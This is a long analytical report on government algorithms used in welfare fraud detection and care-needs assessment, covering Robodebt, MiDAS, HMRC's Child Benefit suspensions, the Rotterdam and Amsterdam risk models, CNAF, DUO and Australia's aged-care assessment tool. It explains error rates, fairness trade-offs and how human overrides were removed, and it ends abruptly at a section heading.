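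Staff had agreed the first two changes at a workshop, and no senior official was responsible for the whole exercise. By October HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants. Some had cancelled a trip, or flown out and come back by ferry. Others had flown from Northern Ireland and returned through Dublin and over the land border. In some cases the child had been born after the supposed absence.

John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, gave MPs the latest results in a September 2026 letter. About 14,400 of the claimants were eligible and 9,300, or 39 percent, were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants were eligible, so the match was wrong for about nine in ten of them.

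The press release for the National Audit Office's audit, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives a much smaller number, "over 8000" eligible claimants, probably because it leaves out 5,327 people whose payments HMRC restored automatically after it brought back a simpler payroll check. HMRC had stopped their payments too, so 14,400 is the better measure of how many families it wrongly cut off.

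The 39 percent is also only an approximate measure of ineligibility. It may be too high because HMRC ended the benefit of people who did not reply, some of whom may have been entitled to it. The number of claimants HMRC counted as ineligible rose from 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February, then fell by 300 as people sent more evidence and asked for their cases to be reconsidered. The figure may also be too low because HMRC let people confirm by phone that they lived in Britain without sending documents, so it may have accepted some who lived elsewhere.

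Within two to four weeks of complaints from claimants and MPs, HMRC had brought back the payroll check, apologised and given people more time. It backdated the payments it restored. It estimates that the exercise saved £60 million. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each.

Britain's case is the closest of the four to an accident. HMRC was short of trained staff, so it removed a check that had been working. But the original design already included stopping payments before asking any questions, and this harmed eligible families even in the pilot that HMRC regarded as a success.

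When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it gave parents a month to prove their eligibility before it stopped any payments. It also restored the payroll check at the start and excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. In almost half of the first 650 or so cases it closed, the parent was ineligible. The matches are therefore only moderately more accurate than before, and still flag more eligible parents than ineligible ones. The important improvement is that eligible parents now continue to be paid while they reply to HMRC's letter.

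### Who had to prove what

In all four cases, the agency could take money from people because they had not proved the agency wrong. The cases differ more in whether an official looked at the claim and how the agency responded to warnings.

| Case | What the claimant had to prove | Who looked at the case first | Response to warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Actual earnings in each fortnight, sometimes years earlier | Nobody, if the claimant did not reply | Continued for nearly five years after the first legal advice |
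| MiDAS | That there was no fraud, within ten days | Nobody, in about 40,000 cases | Stopped fully automated findings in 2015, after lawsuits |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Payment of their full share of the bill | Officials | Changed the repayment rule in 2019, after a court ruling |
| British Child Benefit | Residence in Britain, after payments had stopped | Staff, but without the payroll check | Changed the process within two to four weeks of problems emerging |

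Having an official in the process did not by itself protect people. Dutch officials made the decisions that ruined families, and Michigan's staff took part in thousands of wrongful accusations. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff opened the enquiries and stopped the payments. That may accurately describe who did the work, but without the payroll check, staff had little evidence besides the match of whether a parent had left the country, so for many families the match in effect determined the suspension.

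An official can protect a claimant only by finding information the software doesn't have. In Australia that meant asking the employer for the dates of a job, and in Britain it meant looking at payroll records HMRC already had. Both checks take time, which is partly why agencies automated or simplified them.

It isn't obvious why Britain corrected its mistake in weeks when Australia took years. HMRC had much less to lose by admitting the problem, since its scheme was lawful and only a few months old. Child Benefit also goes to families at many income levels, and some of them probably got the attention of journalists and MPs more easily than people on unemployment benefit do. Australian claimants had complained too, but according to the Royal Commission, the minister Alan Tudge used information about benefit recipients in the media in a way that discouraged criticism of the scheme.

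### Division, not machine learning

Only the Dutch case involved machine learning. The errors in Robodebt and MiDAS came from dividing a total by a number of weeks or fortnights, and the British exercise was a simple match between two sets of records.

This gives people who want more automation a reasonable defence. Averaging was a way to cope with poor data, and an agency that receives each payslip from the employer, as Britain's Universal Credit does for each month's earnings, does not need to average. Better data would have spared the woman in the example her false debt, but would not have helped a Michigan claimant who never opened the questionnaire or a Dutch parent who was €500 short. Agencies also need to decide what happens when the data are wrong, and in all four cases they left the claimant to bear the cost.

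The Australian error was easy to find. Anyone who had put a made-up claimant with six months' work through the system could have seen the false debt. This might encourage supporters of repair, but the department's lawyers had already identified the problem on paper, and the scheme went ahead. Testing would have achieved little unless somebody outside the department could both see the results and stop the system. The Ombudsman was an outside check, but relied on officials to describe the scheme honestly. The Royal Commission therefore recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman's investigations, as well as an auditor for automated decisions.

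Supporters of withdrawal can point to Robodebt and MiDAS as systems that tuning could not have made fair. A ban on automated adverse decisions would have stopped both, but a ban on risk scoring would not, since neither system scored anyone's risk. In Britain, a ban on automated adverse decisions would have worked only if it required staff to look for evidence beyond the match, rather than just carry out the suspension by hand. No ban on software would have saved a Dutch family from losing a whole year's benefit over a few hundred euros, because officials and judges did not need a computer to enforce that rule.

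## Whether fraud-risk scores can be made accurate and fair

A fraud-risk score can do much better than chance and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 300 of 10,000 claimants have irregular claims, and a model flags 1,000 people and catches 150 of the 300. Checking 1,000 people at random would find about 30, so the model finds five times as many. But 850 of the people it flagged did nothing wrong, and it missed the other 150 irregular claims.

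The share of flags that are correct equals the base rate multiplied by the model's improvement over chance. Here that is 3 percent times five, or 15 percent. For half its flags to be correct, the model would have to do nearly 17 times better than chance.

Whether 850 wrong flags are acceptable depends on what officials do next. If an official reviews the file for five minutes and closes it, the claimant may never know. In Rotterdam, a flag could lead to a demand for bank statements, or to a home visit where investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

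### Why fairness measures conflict

A short formula explains why, as Wang and colleagues point out, unequal error rates can be unavoidable. The false positive rate is the share of people with correct claims whom the model flags. It depends on the base rate (p), the share of irregular claims that the model catches (c) and the share of its flags that are correct (v):

false positive rate = c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

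An example with two groups of 10,000 claimants shows where this comes from. The groups differ only in their base rates of irregular claims. In both groups, the model catches half of the irregular claims, and 15 percent of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular claims | 200 (2%) | 500 (5%) |
| Irregular claims the model catches | 100 | 250 |
| All flags | 667 | 1,667 |
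| Wrong flags | 567 | 1,417 |
| People with correct claims | 9,800 | 9,500 |
| False positive rate | 5.8% | 14.9% |

An honest person in group B is more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged as one in group A. The agency could lower group B's false positive rate to group A's 5.8 percent. But if it also kept 15 percent of flags correct, the model would catch only about 19 percent of group B's irregular claims, compared with 50 percent of group A's. People in group A could then complain that the agency was more lenient toward group B.

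This conflict arises only if the base rates really differ. Agencies mostly estimate them from their own past investigations, which may be badly skewed.

### Rotterdam's 315 variables

Rotterdam's model is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the model itself. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how they tested it for Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. They also had the training data, which the city had accidentally disclosed in a web page's code.

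The city had about 30,000 people on welfare. An article written with WIRED and republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city trained the model on 12,707 past investigations. The model had 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people by up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the trees before it, and together they produced a score between 0 and 1. On average, the city sent about 1,000 of the highest scorers to investigators each year.

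The 315 variables included age, gender, neighbourhood and marital status, as well as caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. About 20 concerned language.

Rotterdam evaluated the model and found it only 50 percent better at predicting fraud than random selection. Random checks had found something irregular in about 21 percent of cases, so if the 50 percent refers to the hit rate, about 31 percent of the model's flags would have been correct. The invented model at the start of this section predicts fraud far better, but only 15 percent of its flags are correct because its base rate is a seventh of Rotterdam's. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at Rotterdam's performance curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, since the model finds three irregular claims for every two that random selection would find. But this is a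 small gain given that the city was collecting 315 facts about each person.

The city also defined "fraud" broadly. People on welfare had to report changes in their finances or living situation, and the model was designed to detect any failure to do so, whether or not the person meant to cheat.

Braun and colleagues ran two kinds of test to find out who scored high. In the first, they compared the scores of real people in the training data, such as parents and people without children. In the second, they isolated the effect of a single characteristic by copying the whole data set, changing that characteristic in every record, and scoring everyone again.

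Parents were 1.7 times as common among the high scorers as in the data overall. But when the journalists changed only whether someone had a child, the factor fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from other things that parents tend to have in common. With everything else held constant, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score high. Changing all the language variables from good to poor Dutch made people 2.2 times as likely to score high. Age had the largest effect of any single variable, and younger people scored higher. When the journalists combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

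These tests measured who received high scores, but not whether the scores were accurate. The journalists did not have the results of the investigations, so they could not check whether high-scoring groups had more irregular claims or whether the model made more mistakes about them. Investigators acted on the scores, and according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds.

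The code for Rotterdam's model included a script for testing whether particular groups were over-represented among the high scorers, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. The city said similar internal assessments later found bias that it could not remove. It changed the model's variables four times and suspended the model in 2021.

### Learning from investigations

About half of the people in Rotterdam's training data had some irregularity, compared with 21 percent in the random checks. The city had chosen many of the people in the training data because somebody already suspected them. Some came from anonymous tips, and others from "theme" investigations of a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The city also fed the results of the model's selections back into the data.

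Selection like this can distort a model in more than one direction. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are on welfare, and 50 in each group have irregular claims. Investigators follow neighbours' tips to 40 women and find that 20 have irregular claims. They also check 200 men in a sweep of one neighbourhood and find that 10 do. Half of the women investigated have irregular claims, compared with one in 20 of the men. A model trained on these investigations will rate women as much riskier, even though irregular claims are equally common in both groups and investigators checked five times as many men.

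O'Sullivan describes a different mistake, which is to train on the whole caseload and count everyone who was never investigated as honest. If investigators randomly check 400 men and 100 women, and 5 percent of each have irregular claims, they find 20 men and five women. Men then look four times as risky because investigators checked four times as many of them. Rotterdam trained its model only on people it had investigated, so differences in how the city chose them are more likely to have distorted it. The number of checks alone doesn't show which groups this harmed.

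The data also included too few young people. People under 27 made up almost 7 percent of Rotterdam's welfare population, so a representative file would have had about 880 of them, but this one had 52. The model relied on age more than on anything else, yet it had very few examples of the young people it scored highest.

Random checks give a model better data to learn from and let an agency estimate how many irregular claims its usual methods miss. They are also the only straightforward way to learn whether the rate of irregular claims differs between groups.

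Random checks do burden honest people, especially when few claims are irregular. If 21 percent of claims are irregular, as in Rotterdam, 12,707 random checks would turn up nearly 2,700 irregular claims for a model to learn from. At a base rate of 3 percent, the same number of checks would turn up only about 380, and the agency would have to investigate more than 12,000 honest people. It could reduce that burden by making the checks light, but light checks miss some irregular claims.

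Random selection also leaves officials to decide what counts as irregular. If they forgive a missing bank statement from one claimant and record it as a violation for another, the data will be biased even if both people were chosen at random. Random checks also cannot remove a real difference in base rates. A parent with three part-time jobs has more changes to report than a single person with no work, and therefore more chances to make a mistake. A model trained on a perfectly representative sample would still send more working parents to investigators.

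France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has at least discussed choosing people to check at random. According to November 2025 notes from its ethics working group, the Council of Europe has encouraged agencies since 2017 to give up targeting models, which would mean random selection, or, failing that, to justify them very rigorously. The group thought CNAF would find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks.

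### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid the mistakes that Rotterdam and the national tax authority had made. In 2019 it began designing a model called Smart Check to decide which new welfare applications needed an investigation, a choice that caseworkers made by hand. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would send fewer people to investigators and find errors in a higher share of those cases. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from having to repay a debt. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project in detail.

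The model used 15 characteristics, including a person's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that calculates each characteristic's contribution to the score separately, so that an official can see what raised it. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation. Investigators could not reject an application because of the score alone, and another official made the final decision.

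Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports found in its technical audit that more than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Amsterdam had improved on Rotterdam's choice of variables and type of model, but it still relied on the same kind of data.

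The city's data protection officer, its commission on personal data and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, whose members included people on benefits, asked the city to stop, arguing that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate. The city removed age and some other variables in response, but continued the project.

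### Four ways to measure the same model

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Officials investigated the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the original model that show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Measure | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
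| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three measures, but the model's flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the others merited investigation. These proportions are far higher than in the city's ordinary caseload, so the gaps may differ in size there.

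Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. That aim is reasonable, but honest applicants in one group can still face a higher risk of being flagged than those in another. If a model wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, the shares are equal. But if 900 applicants in the first group are honest and only 500 in the second, an honest applicant's risk is 11 percent in the first group and 20 percent in the second.

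By the city's measure, the original model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before launching a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

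### Reweighting the past

Amsterdam tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, in which each past case would normally count equally. It gave cases that merited investigation less weight if the person had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the person had a Western one. It did the reverse for cases that did not merit investigation. This weakened the link in the training data between irregular claims and characteristics common among non-Western applicants.

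In the next test, the gap in the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants nearly vanished, and the city's internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting made this worse. The city hadn't checked for this because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

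Lighthouse Reports argues that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. That is slightly too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Amsterdam's reweighting, however, added no information about who had made errors. It mainly changed whom the model flagged, so it is not surprising that some groups gained and others lost.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that correcting for one characteristic does not protect people who belong to several groups. A model could be fair to migrants and to women but unfair to migrant women. Such unfairness is also hard to test for. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations, so if 1,600 people apply, each combination has 50 people on average. A city might find two or three wrong flags in each, which is too few to compare.

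### What the pilot proved

In 2023, the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The city says the pilot began in April, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model had mostly increased the number of investigations, while barely changing the chance that an investigation was justified. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council later agreed.

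The city presents the results more favorably, as a qualified success. On its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, it reports that in the final evaluation the model seemed to do better than the old method, that there were fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The city stopped because it could not rule out discrimination with certainty.

Some of this disagreement may come from counting false positives differently. The city's goal was to reduce their proportion, which can fall while their number rises. For example, if caseworkers had sent 100 people to investigators, 55 of them innocent, and the model had sent 130, 70 of them innocent, the proportion would have fallen from 55 to 54 percent, but 15 more innocent people would have been investigated. Even if this explains the disagreement, it does not make the model much better than a caseworker.

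There were probably too many investigations because the model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases merited investigation, which made its cut-off too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting might have overcorrected for nationality, but the gender bias also reversed, and the city had not reweighted for gender.

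Chance may explain part of the result. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men, out of equal numbers of each. Women would have been 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but 80 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about four times in ten. The real counts may have been larger, and Lighthouse Reports describes the gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants as substantial. Still, with 1,600 applications, "inconclusive" fairly describes the gender result. The same doubt applies to the earlier, more encouraging tests, so the pilot also could not establish that reweighting had worked.

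The quality of the comparison with caseworkers is also unclear. The Pulitzer Center account describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register describes a third arrangement, in which an official checked the model's label. If caseworkers did not independently assess the same applications, the city could only compare the pilot with an earlier period, when the applicants and staff may have been different.

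Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than officials, whose biases nobody had tried to correct systematically. De Zwart thought a government should not use people's past behaviour to judge what they will do next, and that more testing would not change this. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems for ministries, would allow profiling people on welfare, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

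Amsterdam's experience is a serious problem for those who want to repair fraud-risk models rather than withdraw them. The city did most of what they recommend, spent around €500,000 and still had no model it was willing to use. They can fairly reply that the testing worked, since the city stopped before the model affected many people. The pilot is good evidence that this model was not ready, but weak evidence that no such model could work, because the city never trained one on a random sample or ran a trial large enough to measure the bias it was worried about.

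### French families and Dutch students

CNAF's score covers far more people. The agency produces about 13 million scores a month, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by La Quadrature du Net, one of the groups suing it. In its description of the model, CNAF (2026) says that local offices choose cases mostly by risk, using the score alongside other methods such as looking for inconsistencies in a file. CNAF had told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the earlier model for bias.

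The agency introduced a new version in January 2026 and published its source code, after refusing to release the code of the model then in use. Publication helps outsiders see which characteristics raise a score, but they would also need the results of the checks to find out how often the model is wrong about each group. La Quadrature du Net says an internal CNAF study from 2025 recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. In a February 2026 court filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) adds that the study examined both the old and new models, so the claimants do not accept that the replacement solved the problem.

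Their case has been before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, since October 2024, and 25 organisations had joined it by early 2026. One argument, in a brief published by the social workers' association ANAS, is that targeting single-parent families discriminates directly on grounds of sex. France's official defender of rights told the court in October 2025 that the score was discriminatory, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026, according to EDRi's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm*, and wanted the judges to refer the case to the European Union's top court, whose ruling could affect scoring across the EU.

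The Dutch student-grant agency, DUO, used a much simpler rule. From 2012 to 2023 it scored students on their type of education, their age, and how far they lived from their parents. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents got higher scores. Distance presumably mattered because a student who claimed to live away from home could more easily be living with parents nearby. The rule did not use ethnicity, and it was easy to understand.

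*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how DUO's algorithm put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage for more than ten years. DUO had scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

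Agencies often cannot check for this kind of disadvantage because European privacy law restricts collecting data on ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested a method that does not need such data. Their program starts with all students in one group and repeatedly splits it to separate students whom the profile often rated high-risk from those it rarely did. It then checks whether the most heavily flagged group really differs from the rest, using students left out of the splitting. That group contained many vocational students who lived near their parents, which nearly restates DUO's rule. The researchers knew that the group overlapped with migration background only because the national statistics office had supplied figures on it. Auditors can use the method to decide where to look, as Holstege and colleagues intend, but cannot learn from it whether ethnicity is involved.

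European law allows an agency to use a rule that affects groups unequally if the agency can justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Accuracy therefore matters legally as well as practically. Rotterdam's score, for example, used 315 facts about people and did only slightly better than chance, so the city would have had trouble arguing that it needed them.

### How large a fair trial would have to be

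These agencies' experience does not prove that a fair score is impossible, but it does show that neither leaving out nationality nor making a rule transparent guarantees fairness. Amsterdam's first model was biased by nationality even though the city had left nationality out, and DUO's fully transparent rule still discriminated.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed systems, despite the research and scrutiny they have attracted. If DWP does run a fair trial of its review model, it would learn most by training the model on random checks and comparing the model's selections with both caseworkers' choices and random selection.

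Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose an agency's model wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people in one group and 8 percent in another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the agency would need about 3,200 honest claimants in each group, or four times as many people as in Amsterdam's whole pilot. Testing rarer groups or combinations of groups would require a larger trial. To estimate how many irregular claims the model missed, officials would also have to check a sample of the people it did not flag.

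Much of this could happen without harming anyone. In Amsterdam's first test, officials investigated flagged applications again with no consequences for the applicants. But the live pilot then produced the opposite pattern of bias, so an agency would have to keep measuring after launch. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, said in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be established once it has happened.

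Even a very large trial can show only that any difference between groups is probably smaller than some amount, which falls short of the certainty Amsterdam asked for. The city's caseworkers would have failed its condition too. Before testing a score, an agency therefore has to decide how large a difference it would accept, on which measure and between which groups. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam council member, complained that the city had spent years on the model without politicians settling questions like these.

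## Algorithms that set how much care a person gets

A needs-assessment algorithm uses a formula to set how many hours of care a person gets. Unlike a fraud score, which an investigation can confirm or refute, the result cannot be checked afterwards against the hours the person really needed. Experienced nurses may disagree about that number, and it depends partly on what the government is willing to pay for. Critics doubt that a formula can account for enough of a person's life to set the hours well.

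### From answers to hours

The formula uses an assessor's answers to place a person in a tier, and the tier fixes the hours or the money. In an invented example, a nurse rates five activities (washing, dressing, eating, using the toilet and getting out of bed) from 0, for no help, to 3, for complete dependence. The total sets the weekly hours:

| Total score | Hours of care a week |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 7 |
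| 5–8 | 14 |
| 9–12 | 24 |
| 13–15 | 35 |

A woman scores 1 for eating and 2 for everything else, so her total is 9 and she gets 24 hours of care a week. A year later, a different nurse visits on a good morning, sees her button a cardigan, and scores her 1 for dressing. Her total is now 8, and she loses ten hours a week. A neighbour whose total falls from 12 to 9 keeps the same 24 hours.

The tiers cause the jump. A formula that gave 2.5 hours per point would have cut the woman's care from 22.5 hours to 20. But it would still not account for anything the questions leave out. She may live alone on the third floor, while another woman with the same score has a husband who can lift her. The designers could add questions about stairs and husbands, but they would then have to decide how many hours to deduct for a husband's help.

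### Arkansas and Idaho

In January 2016, Arkansas started using a formula to set hours of care in a Medicaid programme that pays for home care for elderly and physically disabled people. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgement. Under the new system, they asked claimants a long list of questions, and software used some of the answers to sort people into tiers with fixed hours. Many people lost care although their health had not improved. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

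Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, and other claimants sued the state, with De Liban as one of their lawyers. The lawsuit revealed that the software did not account properly for diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy, an error that mostly reduced people's hours. De Liban also found oddities in the assessments, including one in which the assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because he had no foot.

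The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the formula in 2017. In 2018 a trial judge barred the state from using it, because the state had adopted it without giving the public proper notice and a chance to comment. Citron had described this problem, in which an agency makes a new rule through software. The ruling left Arkansas free to adopt another formula by the correct procedure.

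Idaho used a formula to set yearly Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many budgets fell sharply in 2011, and the state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court made the state disclose it. The state had built the formula from past spending records, but had discarded about two thirds of them because of errors and had not kept testing the result. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process, and that the state's notices did not tell people enough to challenge their budgets. He ordered the state to fix both problems and test the formula regularly.

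The Idaho ruling is more useful to claimants elsewhere, because it dealt with whether the formula worked. But it left the state free to use a better formula. In both states, the serious errors became known only after claimants had sued.

### How Australia removed the override

Support at Home, the Australian programme that pays for care in older people's own homes, began on 1 November 2025. An assessor records the person's mobility, cognition, daily living and wider circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the tool scores this information and applies rules to place the person in one of eight funding levels. A separate algorithm determines how urgently the person should get help.

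The rules are in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. The health department insists the tool isn't AI. The distinction makes no difference to the person whose funding the tool sets, but it puts the tool outside the federal AI policy.

The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports how officials explained the human role at a Senate hearing in April 2026. An assessment can take up to three hours, and about 24 percent take place by phone. Assessors can type notes about anything the set questions miss, but the algorithm does not use them. They help the assessor write a support plan after the software has determined the funding. A second official, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision but cannot change the funding level. When Senator David Pocock asked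 what the delegate was for, an official replied that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers describe the person accurately.

Assessors had expected more power than this. A departmental guide from May 2025 let them accept or adjust the tool's results, and the software had override buttons, according to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025). Yet officials told the Senate that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, delivered in May 2024, to remove the override. If both accounts are right, the guide told assessors they could adjust results about a year after the government had decided to end that power. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare (2026) that the group had intended the tool to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments.

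The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law, show that from November 2025 assessors could still override the tool to recommend a permanent move into a care home or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They could not use the override to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

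Senator Paul Scarr objected that Parliament had never approved this ban. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, said he had found it on page 37 of a user guide and that rule 81-10 did not mention overriding. He may be right about the wording, but the Aged Care Act has much the same effect. It requires officials to classify people by the method in the rules, so they have no legal power to set a different level.

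This also changes what counts as a mistake. An assessor's wrong answer makes the result legally wrong, but if every answer is right, the result is legally correct even when the funding is far too low for the person to live safely.

### What the department had tested

The department says the algorithm is based on data from more than 22,000 assessments. These assessments came from a three-month trial that started in April 2023. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data, and the review, included in the released papers, is much more cautious than the department's talking points.

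Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. It called such a trial period prudent. It did not examine the modelling, and its scope excluded whether the system could replace a human decision-maker. It also found that assessors seldom used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Taylor Fry assumed that a person might still make the final decision, so its review can't justify removing the override.

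The department collected more evidence and used over 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm. But Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials admitted they had not consulted anyone on the final version.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that errors compound across the 11 established clinical tests in the IAT. If each test were right 95 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right only 57 percent of the time. But assessors don't use every test on every person, and when a formula adds scores, a score that is too high can offset one that is too low. How much the errors matter depends on how the formula combines the tests and how close the person is to a threshold. The article's stronger objection is that no study has checked how well the assessments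 predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them.

### Equal treatment for equal answers

The government defends the change by arguing that the old system was unfair. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the Senate hearing that people with similar needs had received very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20 to 25 percent of the old home care packages approved in 2024–25 were at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60 percent. People had also built up A$4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh took as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

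Neither figure is conclusive, because a region may have frailer applicants and people may leave money unspent when they can't find a carer. Still, the gap between 25 and 60 percent is large enough that assessors' habits probably account for some of it. Public money is limited, so a generous assessor in one town can mean a longer wait for someone in another. Critics who want to return to clinical judgement alone, as Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* seems to, need to explain how they would deal with this inconsistency.

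The formula guarantees only that people with the same answers get the same level. Assessors still choose the answers, and one may record "some help" where another records "a lot". Pugh himself said that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it". The department has gone further and blamed assessors when the tool produces a wrong result, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. If that is right, the department has not removed the differences between assessors but moved them from the choice of funding level to the answers, where they are harder to notice.

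The algorithm can also be consistently wrong about a group of people. Motor neurone disease destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and someone who can walk in March may be unable to by July. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the tool repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent such cases were. In April 2026, *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm*, by the charity MND Australia, called for an examination of the algorithm itself as well as the complaints about it. On 3 June the government created a priority pathway for people with the disease. This was a sensible repair, but people with other fast-moving illnesses may need a priority pathway too. It also took seven months, when a clinician able to override the algorithm could have acted on the first case.

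### What the review figures can show

Between November 2025 and early June 2026, people asked for 989 reviews of assessment decisions, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. Allowing for the shorter period, that is about ten times the earlier rate. By June the department had finalised 606 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
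| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in Liao's figures | 65 |

Of the 224 review requests that ended with the decision affirmed or changed, 59 percent led to a change. That reflects badly on the department, but it isn't the tool's error rate, because people with a wrong result are more likely to ask for a review.

Reviewers also had to use the same algorithm, so it may have underrated the needs of some of the 92 people whose decisions the department affirmed, even though their answers were right.

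Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when their clients have more funding, and examples like these are not a random sample, so they are evidence that incorrect results happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

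### The Senate, the Ombudsman and the January 2027 route

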